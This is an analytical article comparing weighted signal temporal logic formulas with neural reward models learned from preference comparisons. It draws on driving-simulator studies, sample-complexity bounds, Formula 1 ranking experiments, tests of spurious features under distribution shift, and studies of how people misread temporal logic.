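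The researchers repeated only the stop-sign questions, so we can't tell whether the pedestrian scores are higher because people answered more consistently or because the predicates in that scene's rule better describe their preferences.

### The safety test

A separate test in the study used one participant's fifty stop-sign comparisons, all between lawful trajectories. The researchers simulated a hundred trajectories that broke the rule and paired each with a lawful one. They first trained each model on the original fifty comparisons and tested it on the hundred mixed pairs. Then they added fifty of the mixed pairs to the training data, with the lawful trajectory marked as preferred, and tested on the rest.

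| Lawful trajectory ranked higher | Weighted formula | Linear Bradley–Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on lawful pairs only | 100% | 40% | 31% |
| Fifty unlawful examples added | 100% | 87% | 100% |

The formula's 100% accuracy follows from soundness rather than learning, so random weights would also have scored 100%. The training accuracy shows the same thing. With lawful pairs only, the formula got 46 out of 50 training comparisons right, or 92%. Adding 50 pairs that it couldn't get wrong brings the total to 96 out of 100, which matches the 96% that Karagulle and colleagues report.

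The baselines' results in the first row are more informative. Both baselines scored below 50%, so they ranked the unlawful trajectory higher more often than not. This is probably because they extrapolated from comparisons between lawful trajectories. If someone prefers gentle braking among cars that all stop, the model learns to favor gentle braking, and a car that never stops brakes the most gently. Including robustness as a feature didn't prevent this, because robustness is always positive for lawful trajectories, so the training data contained no evidence that falling below zero is worse than any other change of the same size.

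Training on fifty unlawful examples eliminated most of the errors. The support vector machine then made no mistakes on fifty test pairs, although its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The linear model still ranked the violation higher in roughly one pair in eight. Karagulle and colleagues point out that such examples can be hard to get, because nobody wants to stage dangerous driving on real roads and simulated violations may not be realistic.

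The comparison favors the formula, though, because the formula was given the rule and the baselines had to infer it. A designer who can write the rule down could also use it as a filter, ranking any trajectory that obeys the rule above any that breaks it. The linear model would then only compare trajectories that both obey the rule or both break it. With this filter, the linear model or a neural reward model would also score 100%. The weighted formula's advantage is that it enforces the rule and ranks the trajectories in a single expression. The score also measures agreement with the rule rather than with the participant, who may sometimes prefer the trajectory that breaks it.

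### Twelve questions in a driving simulator

Karagulle and colleagues say that answering questions about fifty pairs could be overwhelming. In their 2024 paper on online learning, they instead chose each question based on the previous answers and asked at most twelve. Eleven participants sat in the cabin of a large driving simulator and watched pairs of drives, either past a pedestrian at a stop sign or overtaking on a highway. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 lawful trajectories for each scene, guided only by a word such as "cautious" or "aggressive".

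The formulas for these scenes contain more than traffic laws. The pedestrian formula also limits acceleration to 10 and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 30. Any reasonable driver satisfies both limits, and Karagulle and colleagues say they included them to give the formula more weights for capturing preferences. The logic therefore has hand-made features too, since these predicates serve only to describe driving style.

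After the training questions, each participant answered three validation questions, which compared the trajectory that the fitted formula ranked highest with the lowest-ranked one, the middle-ranked one and a random one. The researchers discarded one participant's overtaking data, which left 21 cases and 63 validation answers. The formula matched 94% of the training answers and 79% of the validation answers (about 50 of 63), with a standard error of about 5 percentage points on the validation figure.

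Agreement rose to 86% in the cases where the method had put at least 99% probability on one set of weights. Only four cases fell below that threshold, and in three of them the formula predicted at most one of three validation answers correctly. The percentages imply that it got about six out of twelve right across all four, which is no better than guessing. Four cases are few, but the probability may be useful for identifying when not to trust the formula. The number of times people asked to see a drive again was not useful for this. One participant asked for no replays and another for five, and the formula matched every answer from both.

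The 79% isn't comparable with the 77.0% and 91.4% from the first study, because comparing a person's supposed favourite with their supposed least favourite should be easier than comparing two random trajectories. The researchers also didn't test a rival model on these answers. If most people like the same few smooth drives, a fixed ranking with no personalisation could have done well too.

Simulations give a rough idea of what accuracy to expect. Each simulated person answered up to twenty questions exactly as a weighted formula dictated, with weights that weren't among the method's candidates. The fitted formula then agreed with these people on 88% of all possible pairs in the pedestrian scene and 83% in the overtaking scene. So the method gets 12% to 17% of answers wrong even for someone whose preferences fit the formula perfectly and who never answers by mistake. Agreement with real people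 was not much lower, at 79%, although their validation questions were of a different kind.

The learned rankings sometimes separate trajectories that look alike. Two of the pedestrian drives follow a similar pattern, yet the formula fitted to one participant ranked them second and eleventh out of 17, and the formula fitted to another ranked them thirteenth and fifth. Karagulle and colleagues take this as a sign that temporal logic captures subtler characteristics than the distance between trajectories does. The separation could also be noise. None of the six participants whose question logs they examined was asked to compare those two drives, so no direct answer confirms either ranking.

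### Other studies of drivers

Larger human studies of driving rules have addressed different questions. Karagulle and colleagues cite Helou and colleagues, who studied more than 65 participants to find a consensus on what counts as reasonable driving rather than one person's taste. They also cite Karlsson and colleagues, who used comparisons to place drivers on a scale from defensive to aggressive.

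Neither of the two driving studies trained a neural network on its participants' answers. The first would be easy to extend by training a network on the same 35 comparisons per person and testing it on the same splits. But with 400 answers per scene, a difference of less than about three percentage points between the network and the formula would be hard to distinguish from chance.

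## Does a formula need fewer comparisons than a neural network?

In the driving study, Karagulle and colleagues fitted a weighted formula to 35 comparisons per person, and it performed about as well as two simple baselines. A network would plausibly need more comparisons, because a designer who writes a template has already ruled out most of the rewards that a network could learn. The evidence for this is a theorem about finite sets of candidates and some experiments on models that only partly resemble temporal formulas.

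### Counting the candidates

Suppose the right formula is somewhere in a list of $N$ candidates, each of which predicts a winner for every pair of trajectories. A person who follows that formula exactly answers $m$ randomly chosen comparisons, and the learner keeps any formula that agrees with every answer. Call a formula bad if it would get more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new comparisons wrong. A bad formula survives one comparison with a probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and it survives all $m$ with a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that any bad formula survives is therefore at most $N e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

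$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln N + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big).$$

A vocabulary of twenty symbols, each an operator or a ready-made predicate such as "speed is at most 30", allows at most $20^{10}$ formulas of ten symbols, or about ten trillion. The natural logarithm of that number is 30.0, so the bound for 10% error and 95% confidence is $(30.0 + 3.0)/0.1$, or about 330 comparisons.

The number is this small because it grows only logarithmically with $N$. Doubling the vocabulary to forty symbols adds about 70 comparisons, and doubling the formula's length adds 300. *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts* (2023) uses the same kind of count for description logic, a family of languages for defining categories. The number of examples there also grows with the length of the expression times the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

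People make mistakes, though, and their taste may not match any formula on the list. Without a perfect candidate, the learner can only choose the formula with the fewest errors on the training comparisons and hope that it does about as well on new ones. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) describes guarantees of this type for classifiers built on STL: the error on new data is at most the training error plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. For a finite list, the requirement becomes

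$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\Big(\ln N + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Big),$$

which is about 1,700 comparisons in the example. With that many, a formula that gets 20% of the training comparisons wrong will get at most 30% of new ones wrong, with 95% confidence. This doesn't mean that the chosen formula is within 10 percentage points of the best one on the list. The best formula may have looked worse in training than it really is while the chosen one looked better, so that guarantee needs a margin of 5 points on each side and about 6,700 comparisons.

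### Why the bound can't settle the question

These numbers are worst-case guarantees, so they hold whichever formula is right and whatever kinds of trajectory the pairs come from. The calculation also counts each of the ten trillion strings as a separate way for the learner to go wrong, although many aren't valid formulas and many others rank trajectories identically ("P and Q" is the same as "Q and P"). In practice, a learner could need far fewer comparisons.

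The bound also assumes that someone can search the list for the right formula, which can be hard even with enough data to identify it. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, studied three temporal logics over true-or-false statements and showed that learning a formula from examples is NP-complete when the number of operators such as "and" and "until" is unlimited. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

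For a large network, the same count gives a number that is far too high. A reward network with 30 inputs and three hidden layers of 256 units has about 140,000 parameters. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, the number of possible networks is finite, and the first formula above gives about 31 million comparisons. Yet networks of this size learn good rewards from 1,000 comparisons in the aircraft experiments described below. The count includes every function the network could represent, even erratic ones that happen to fit the data, and training rarely produces those. The 31 million is a valid upper limit, but it is too loose to estimate how many comparisons a network needs. A smaller upper limit for formulas therefore doesn't prove that they need fewer comparisons.

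### Formulas can be large too

The ten-symbol example has no weights, whereas weighted STL can have one for every time step. Karagulle and colleagues fitted a formula to the finishing orders of three past Formula 1 races at Monza, each 53 laps long. A clause such as "on every lap, the lap time is at most 150 seconds" has 53 weights. The formula has four clauses that span the race, for a total of 212 weights. A fifth clause, about the starting position, has two weights, and the "and" that joins the clauses has five. That makes 219 weights, not counting those inside the formula's if–then statements.

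If each weight could take only ten values, the first bound would require about 5,100 comparisons. Three races of twenty cars provide a total of 570. A designer could use the same weight for every lap within a clause, which would leave five weights and reduce the bound to about 145. However, the formula could no longer learn which laps matter most.

Karagulle and colleagues tested the fitted formula on the 2025 race. With cars that did not finish included, it ordered 85.3% of pairs correctly in both the training races and the new one. A smaller version, with no lap-time clause and 54 fewer weights, ordered 90.2% of the training pairs correctly but only 64.7% of the new ones. The smaller formula overfitted much more, but this comes from a single test race, and both versions scored 81.7% when the researchers excluded the non-finishers.

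The number of weights is a poor guide to how many comparisons a formula needs, as it is for a network. Karagulle and colleagues (2026) show that joining a formula to a copy of itself with "and" adds weights without making any new ranking possible.

### What the expert contributes

In the ten-symbol example, the choice of formula accounts for 300 of the 330 comparisons. An expert who writes the formula's structure in advance makes those 300 unnecessary. Choosing the twenty symbols may save even more, since someone had to know that speed near a crossing matters and that the colour of the car doesn't. Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires domain knowledge and skill in writing temporal logic.

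Using an expert is reasonable, but it gives the formula an advantage if the network starts from raw positions and velocities. A fairer test would give the network the same predicates. For the street rule, its inputs would be the margins $30 - v$ and $5 - v$ at every step, so it would not have to learn the speed limit. It would still have to learn how the margins combine over time, which a template already specifies. No one appears to have run this test with a temporal formula. The closest experiments gave the same features to a network and a different kind of readable model.

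### Reward trees against networks

A reward tree puts each step of a trajectory through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the altitude below 50?". Each path ends in a leaf with a fixed reward, and the trajectory's score is the sum of its steps' rewards. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced a way to learn such trees from comparisons.

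Like temporal formulas, reward trees are small and consist of threshold tests that people can read. But they have no "always" or "eventually", they add up rewards where robustness takes minima and maxima, and they don't guarantee that a trajectory that satisfies the rule scores higher than one that violates it. The learner also has to find the tree's structure from the comparisons, whereas the designer of a template supplies the formula's structure.

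*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) compared trees with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks. In Follow, a jet has to turn and fly in formation with another. In Chase, it has to pursue an erratically moving jet while staying above a safe altitude. In Land, it approaches a runway. Both models received the same 30 features, which the researchers had chosen with the help of aerospace engineers, and 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories. A program answered the comparisons by applying a hidden reward without error.

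The researchers then measured the resulting policies' regret under the hidden reward. A regret of 0 means a policy did as well as one that used the hidden reward directly, and 1 means it did no better than random control. The table gives the median regret over ten runs.

| Regret | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The network did better on every task, although the tree was never far behind and typically had only about twenty leaves. On Follow and Land, the tree ordered more of the collected comparisons correctly than the network did, but the agent trained with the tree's reward still flew worse. The gap was widest on Follow, where the hidden reward is a weighted sum of three features, which a tree can only approximate in steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as the hidden reward becomes more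 complicated, but say that this needs further experiments.

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the same experiments, reports the most relevant test, in which both models were trained on less data. Neither model got much worse with a quarter of the comparisons, and neither improved much with more than 1,000. Both also tolerated up to about 20% wrong answers. The network stayed ahead in most settings, but its lead tended to shrink as the data became scarcer or less reliable, except that random errors didn't reduce its lead at ranking trajectories.

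This is weak evidence that small, structured models cope better with little data, because each setting had only five runs and 250 comparisons is still seven times as many as each driver supplied for training. It is also evidence against a large advantage, since the network, despite its 140,000 parameters, didn't need noticeably more comparisons than a tree with twenty leaves once it had the same expert features.

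### Giving a network symbolic hints

Symbols can also help a network learn without replacing it. In *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2022), Verma and Metcalf add two penalties to the usual training loss. One steers reward toward steps that help a second model predict where the trajectory ends, and the other toward steps that most influence a classifier's prediction of which trajectory the person chose. In the symbolic version, these helper models use statements such as "at the left edge" instead of raw observations. The penalties are soft, so enough comparisons can override them.

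The test used an 8-by-8 grid in which an agent should travel from one corner to the opposite one. A program judged the comparisons without error. The method used 40 comparisons to learn a suitable reward and a policy that reached the goal. PEBBLE, a standard neural method that trains several reward networks and selects pairs for comparison where the networks' predictions differ, needed at least 96.

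The symbols account for only part of that saving. When the same penalties were computed from raw observations, the agent still reached the goal, although the learned reward was less accurate. Verma and Metcalf then forced all rewards to be negative, as they are in the true reward. On this small problem, that constraint was enough for plain PEBBLE to find the best policy too, although its learned reward was further from the true one (a distance of 0.82 against 0.54, where 0 is a perfect match).

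Another option is to collect more information with each answer. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, people also label the reasons for their choice, and the network learns to predict those labels along with the rewards.

### Starting from earlier tasks

Some published figures make networks seem to need more comparisons than they do. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) drew 100,000 comparisons from 500 trajectories to train small groups of networks in one experiment. A program judged the comparisons, so there was little reason to use fewer, and the figure doesn't show how many the networks needed.

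Neural reward models can need a large number of comparisons. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reports that PEBBLE needed 25,000 to teach a simulated robot arm to open a drawer. Hejna and Sadigh first trained the reward network on ten earlier tasks to find parameters that adapt to a new task after a few updates. The robot then reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of six new tasks, with a twentieth of PEBBLE's comparisons. A twentieth of 25,000 is still 1,250, which is a lot to ask of one person.

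Transfer can reduce the number of comparisons much further when the new task resembles the old ones. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, trained neural networks in advance for a range of driving preferences. During driving, the program only had to identify which of these preferences the person had, and it asked a question only when the expected benefit was large enough. In simulation, it scored higher than two other methods of choosing questions and asked fewer questions.

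The finite bound also applies to a library of ready-made neural rewards, because it depends on the number of candidates and not on how complicated each one is. If one of 1,000 such rewards is exactly right, about 100 random comparisons are enough for 10% error and 95% confidence. That is fewer than the 330 needed for the ten-symbol formulas, even if each reward has millions of parameters.

Work from 2026 starts from much larger models. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) builds its reward model on a general vision-language network with about four billion parameters, then trains it on comparisons of robot behaviour. *Grana* (2026) adapts a model of similar size already trained to judge shorter robot tasks. This pretraining reduced its error by 16% to 28% with 15 to 100 labelled trajectories. After learning to judge an assembly task on one robot, the model needed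 ten labelled trajectories from a second robot to predict scores there with an average error of about half a point on a nine-point scale. The labels were scores, which carry more information than comparisons, so these ten trajectories can't be compared directly with the 35 pairs in the driving study.

Some methods skip retraining for each new person or task. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a transformer a person's earlier choices between text responses as input, and the transformer predicts the next choice. *PrefO2O* (2026) transfers preferences from earlier tasks to a new one without new comparisons.

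### Asking better questions

A comparison yields at most one bit of information, as *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) points out. If every answer eliminated half of the remaining formulas, 44 answers would identify one of the ten trillion formulas. Random questions usually eliminate far fewer, because most formulas rank the easy pairs the same way.

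Choosing better questions requires estimating where the reward model is uncertain. This is simple with a finite list of weights, which Karagulle and colleagues used to limit their online driving study to twelve questions, but it is harder with a large network. The method in *Subspace Inference* tracks uncertainty only within a small subspace of the network's parameters. It needed about as many comparisons as four other Bayesian neural methods, or fewer, but these tests did not include a formula.

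The benefit of choosing which questions to ask varies widely. With the number of answers fixed at 100,000, *RENEW* (2026) roughly halved the final error on a sliding-tile puzzle by asking about cases on which several networks disagreed, although those networks were learning how the puzzle works rather than a reward. For language models, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains over earlier methods, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds that choosing questions at random is hard to beat when models already have strong pretraining. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, find that disagreement helps to locate errors but warn that several models can agree on the same wrong answer.

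A count of new comparisons leaves out the data that pretraining requires. Hejna and Sadigh needed ten related tasks, and they used the known rewards of those tasks to generate the answers for pretraining. These tasks give the network much of the information it needs before the first new comparison, as the expert's template does for the formula. *UBP2* (2026) learns without any earlier data or pretrained models, on the grounds that this is a more realistic test of how much feedback a method requires.

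## Which holds up on behaviour unlike the training data?

A reward model has to score trajectories unlike the ones people compared, such as those on a road with a different layout or those where a planner proposes a manoeuvre that no driver in the data tried. A formula has an advantage on these trajectories, but only for some pairs. If one trajectory satisfies the formula and the other violates it, the first always scores higher, however unfamiliar both are. If both satisfy it, their order depends on learned weights, which can be wrong for much the same reasons as a network's scores.

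### What the guarantee covers

In their paper on rankings, Karagulle and colleagues calculate how far soundness limits the possible rankings before any weights are learned. Ten trajectories can be ranked in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. If five satisfy the formula and five violate it, the formula can produce at most 5! × 5! = 14,400 of these rankings, or 0.4%, whatever its weights. Of the 45 pairwise comparisons, soundness settles the 25 between a satisfying and a violating trajectory, and the weights settle the other 20. The first 25 also hold on unfamiliar trajectories because the proof of soundness doesn't depend on the training data.

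A weaker guarantee covers some of the other 20. In a formula without "not", such as the street rule, raising a margin never lowers the score, so a trajectory whose margins are all at least as large as another's never scores below it. But most pairs involve a trade-off, such as a better margin at step 2 and a worse one at step 4, and then only the weights determine which trajectory scores higher.

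Soundness also takes the formula and its inputs as given. In the driving study by Karagulle and colleagues, the rule for the pedestrian scene is

$$\Box\big[(p \wedge x \le x_{\text{cross}}) \Rightarrow \big((x \le x_{\text{cross}}\; \mathcal{U}\; \neg p) \wedge v \le v_{\text{lim}}\big)\big],$$

where $p$ means that a pedestrian is present, $x$ is the car's position and $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". Whenever a pedestrian is there and the car hasn't passed the crosswalk, the car must stay behind it until the pedestrian has gone, and keep its speed below a limit. Since $p$ is either true or false, its margin is plus infinity or minus infinity.

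Suppose a camera misses the pedestrian, so $p$ is false at every step and its value is minus infinity. "If P then Q" means "not P, or Q". The "and" in P takes the smaller of its two values, so P is also minus infinity. "Not" turns this into plus infinity, and "or" takes the larger value, so the formula's robustness is plus infinity at every step. A car that drives through the crosswalk at 80 km/h then gets the highest possible score, above every car that stopped for a pedestrian its camera detected. The detector behind $p$ would probably be a neural network, which can also make errors on unfamiliar images.

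A formula can also omit a requirement. The study's stop-sign rule requires the car to stop at a position of at least $x_{\text{stop}}$. The rule as printed sets no upper limit, so if position increases in the direction of travel, a car that stops in the middle of the intersection satisfies it. The formula scored 100% in the study's safety test, against 40% and 31% for the baselines, but the test measures agreement with this written rule and can't reveal what the rule omits.

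### Three old races and a new one

The Formula 1 experiment by Karagulle and colleagues tests the learned part of a formula on new data, with the Monza races of 2021, 2022 and 2024 for training and the 2025 race for testing. They left out 2023 because a false start had shortened that race to 51 laps. The formula joins five clauses with "and":

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Progress | at some point, the share of the lap completed is at least 0 |
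| Start | the car is 20th or better at the start |
| Gap | its lap time is within 30 seconds of that of the car in front |
| Lap time | every lap takes at most 150 seconds, after corrections for fuel and pit stops |
| Pit stops | every stop takes at most 30 seconds |

The gap and lap-time clauses don't apply when a safety car or yellow flags slow the field.

These thresholds are so loose that nearly every ordinary race satisfies them, so the experiment tests the learned ranking but barely tests the guarantee. The one exception, which looks accidental, is a car that starts 20th. Its margin on the second clause is exactly zero, and no weights can raise its total above zero. In every future race, the formula will therefore predict that this car loses to any car with a positive score, even when that is wrong, as it might be if a fast driver starts last because of a penalty.

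The table shows the percentage of pairs in the correct order. The sampling columns average 1,000 repeats, each of which kept the best of 10,000 random settings. The ± figures are standard deviations. The solver columns show results for the best weights the MILP solver found in four hours.

| | Sampling, training | Sampling, 2025 | Solver, training | Solver, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only, full formula | 86.7 | 82.5 ± 2.6 | 92.9 | 81.7 |
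| Finishers only, no lap-time clause | 86.7 | 82.5 ± 2.5 | 93.9 | 81.7 |
| All cars, full formula | 81.2 | 78.8 ± 10.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| All cars, no lap-time clause | 81.3 | 78.9 ± 10.0 | 90.2 | 64.7 |

Among finishers, the solver fitted the old races 6 to 7 points better than sampling did, but it was no better on the new race. The extra accuracy came from details of the old races that weren't present in the new one.

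With retirements included, only the version without lap times did worse on the new race. Karagulle and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and suggest a stronger penalty on the weights or a more representative formula. The sampling results don't support the conclusion that the lap-time clause made the formula generalise. Random sampling averaged 78.8% with the clause and 78.9% without it. The standard deviation was about 10 points, so the solver's 85.3% and 64.7% are both within the range that sampling often produced.

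Misplacing just two cars could also account for most of the gap. Twenty cars make 190 pairs, so the two formulas ordered about 162 and 123 pairs correctly, a difference of 39. A formula that puts the bottom two cars at the top gets at least 36 pairs wrong. The percentages fit a race with two non-finishers, because 81.7% is 125 of the 153 pairs among 18 cars, and correctly ordering all 37 pairs that involve the other two brings the total to 162. This explanation is a guess, since the paper doesn't list the errors by car and the researchers fitted separate weights with and without the non-finishers.

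As Karagulle and colleagues stress, the weights carried over to new cars, teams and drivers, but the circuit and the number of laps stayed the same, and there was only one test race. They also ranked the 2025 finishers using only the laps completed so far, and got more than 85% of pairs right after fifteen laps. They had no neural baseline, and they didn't test the simpler prediction that everyone finishes in the order they started. That test would help because starting position was the most important clause among finishers.

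### How a network learns the wrong feature

No part of a neural reward model is guaranteed to hold on behaviour unlike the training data. Researchers have studied one failure in detail, which Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) call reward confusion in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. Suppose the true reward depends on one feature, but a second feature nearly always accompanies it in the training data. A model that uses the second feature explains the recorded choices almost as well, so training may produce a model that relies on either feature. The mistake stays hidden until the model is applied to behaviour that has one feature without the other.

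Chen and colleagues built six small grid tasks to provoke reward errors on behaviour unlike the training data. In three of them, the agent has to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stands still. Successful agents in the training data walk straight to the goal and stop there, so calm water predicts success. A reward model that learns to reward calm water will reward an agent for standing still anywhere. Only the agent's behaviour changes between training and testing, while the environment stays the same. Optimising the reward causes such shifts, which also matter for reward hacking.

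In the other three tasks, the environment changes between training and testing. About 90% of the time during training, the goal is in its usual place, or the key the agent must fetch has its usual colour. During testing, the goal can be elsewhere and the key can be any colour.

The researchers limited poor trajectories to a tenth of the data because failures are expensive to collect in real settings. The driving study had even less variety, because its participants saw only lawful trajectories.

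On a task with a row of lava to cross, the standard neural method averaged a return of 8.7 over five runs with 300 comparisons, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The spread was wide because some runs learned the real goal and others the spurious one. In a separate set of 25 runs, the standard method failed six times. A method designed by Chen and colleagues, which picks informative trajectories and sorts them into a single ranking, failed twice, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.08). Some runs of the standard method still failed with 900 comparisons, and its results became as consistent as the new method's only at 1,500.

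### Swapped colours and changed scenes

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested a neural reward model based on the Bradley–Terry model. In their simulation, a robot arm faces a red cube and a blue cube and should handle the larger one. During training, the larger cube always had the same colour within each task, so colour was a perfect but misleading predictor of the right cube. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the model still preferred the right trajectory. A program supplied the comparisons.

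| Accuracy | States, training colours | States, swapped | Images, training colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 99% | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 100% | 83% | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 87% | 100% | 5% |

An accuracy of 5% is much worse than guessing, and means that the model followed the colour almost every time. The loss of accuracy varied a lot, though. The pushing model that took a list of state measurements as input lost almost nothing, while every model that worked from images lost at least 39 points. In a further test, the misleading feature was the background. On one pushing task, the preferred trajectories had a blue background and the others a grey one, and on a second task the colours were reversed. After each task's colours were swapped, accuracy was 23% on the first task and 11% on the second.

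Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the standard models. If colour and size always go together, extra comparisons add no evidence about which one matters. In Chen and colleagues' tasks, some of the data broke the pattern, so more data eventually helped.

More varied training worked better. Hwang and colleagues trained one image-based model on all four tasks, and its accuracy on pulling after the swap rose from 5% to 59%. The larger cube was red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two. Adding a stated reason for each choice ("the cube is larger") raised accuracy to 98%. Their method splits the network's representation of a trajectory into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the choice. Reasons helped even when only a quarter of the comparisons had them. With state inputs, accuracy on picking up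 was then 78%, compared with 54% for a single-task model without reasons.

The same thing can happen to a driving reward. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), the reward model had probably learned to associate grey with the road and green with the grass. When both colours changed, it could no longer guide the planner reliably. According to the paper, such models tend to cope with smaller changes, and a few new examples and comparisons would typically be enough to correct for them.

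Reward models for text also rely on such shortcuts. In the mathematics part of a popular benchmark, the better solution always gave its final answer in a box and the worse one gave it under a heading. When *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats and left the mathematics alone, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. Other harmless edits pushed some models' accuracy below chance. Training a model to give similar scores to paraphrases cut its average loss of accuracy on ordinary chat from 15 points to 8. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) instead tested whether reward models adapt when the prompt calls for a particular style, such as a terse legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. The best of 24 models ordered 70% of pairs correctly and picked the right response out of four 49% of the time. These results concern text, so they don't show how often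 a model of robot or driving behaviour would fail.

However, in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method built on a pretrained video model kept its performance when the lighting, the objects' appearance or the background changed. This was an easier test than a colour swap, because the method could learn from unlabelled clips of the changed scenes. *Robometer* (2026) trains one large reward model, partly on comparisons between entire robot videos, for use on new tasks and robots. Pretraining on varied data should break many accidental correlations, as mixing the cube tasks did, but a fixed set of comparisons can still contain new ones.

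None of these experiments included a temporal formula. The closest comparison is in *RoboScape-R* (2025), which tested several rewards for a simulated robot arm in unfamiliar scenes. A hand-written rule based on the simulator's physical state still gave sensible rewards, because the new objects didn't affect it. A learned reward not trained on the new scenes gave meaningless ones. Even with sensible rewards, the arm trained with the rule sometimes failed to lower its gripper and put the object down. Only a policy trained with a large learned model of the environment succeeded in the new scenes. The rule wasn't written in temporal logic, and the learned reward wasn't fitted to human preference comparisons.

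### Can a formula's weights latch on to a spurious feature?

*GIFT* (2026) distinguishes two ways a learned reward can fail when conditions change. The reward may be misspecified, or it may score unfamiliar inputs unreliably. The second can happen whatever form the reward takes, so it can also affect a reward defined by weights in a formula.

Formulas do have fewer features to depend on than networks. If no predicate mentions colour, no choice of weights can make a formula score red cubes higher for being red. This protection comes from the designer's choice of predicates, so a network given only the same margins would have it too. A formula can still depend too heavily on the features it does contain, and in weighted STL these always include the time step, which is easy to overlook.

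The street rule shows how this can go wrong. A passenger preferred car A, which slowed gently towards a crossing at step 3, to car C, which braked at the last moment. Lowering the weight on step 2 from 1 to 0.2 reproduced that choice. The passenger cared about the approach to the crossing, but the weight is attached to step 2. On another street the crossing comes at step 4, and two new cars drive towards it:

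| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car D, speed | 28 | 26 | 15 | 4 | 15 |
| Car E, speed | 20 | 20 | 28 | 4 | 28 |

D slows down gradually, while E speeds up, brakes hard and speeds up again, so the same passenger would presumably prefer D. The weight at step 2 reduces D's margin there from 4 to 0.8, which becomes D's score. It reduces E's margin from 10 to 2, so E's score is still the 1 it gets from slowing to 4 km/h. The formula therefore ranks E above D. With every weight at 1, the two would have tied, so learning from A and C made the formula worse on the new street.

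The mistake has the same cause as the cube failures, because "step 2" was always "just before the crossing" in the training data. The damage is more limited, since both cars obeyed the rule and a car that exceeded 30 km/h would still rank below them. A neural reward model doesn't guarantee that ranking unless someone adds the rule as a filter.

Broader data also helps here. If the training comparisons include both streets, the model can fit both choices by lowering the weights on steps 3 and 4 to 0.2 and leaving the others at 1. A and D then score 1, while C and E score 0.4.

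## Can people read and check a learned formula?

The formula that ranked car E above car D had a visible flaw. It gave step 2 a weight of 0.2, although nothing special happens at that step on the new street. A designer who looked at the weights first might have caught this. Nobody would try this check on a neural reward model, because a reader can't interpret its 140,000 parameters one by one. Advocates of temporal logic often cite this difference as a main reason to use it.

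"Reading" a formula can mean putting it into words, such as "never exceed 30, and at some point slow down to 5 or less" for the street rule. It can also mean predicting from car B's speeds that it breaks the rule, or looking for behaviour that satisfies the rule but is still unacceptable, such as driving on the pavement. A safety check needs this last kind of reading, which is much harder because the reader has to think about every trajectory the formula allows. In experiments, people are fairly good at paraphrasing a short formula or judging a single trajectory, but bad at finding faults.

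### Common misreadings

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misread linear temporal logic (LTL), an older logic related to STL that applies "always", "eventually" and "until" to true-or-false statements instead of measured quantities. They first had 90 students write and answer questions to find out which caused trouble. They then tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had seen LTL before, and 11 later students who thought aloud as they worked.

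| Wrong answers | Students, 2021 | Researchers | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The participants also judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. Of 728 such answers, 82 (11%) showed one of the misreadings the researchers had catalogued.

The high error rate for writing formulas is a problem for templates, since a person has to write them. Working engineers would probably make fewer errors than the 2021 students, because the researchers asked the students to check only the syntax of their formulas and not to test their meaning with software.

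When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was leaving out an "always". In the street rule, $v \le 30$ without "always" applies only to the first step. Car B was doing 20 km/h then, so it would satisfy the rule and score 1, the same as car A, despite reaching 34 km/h at step 5.

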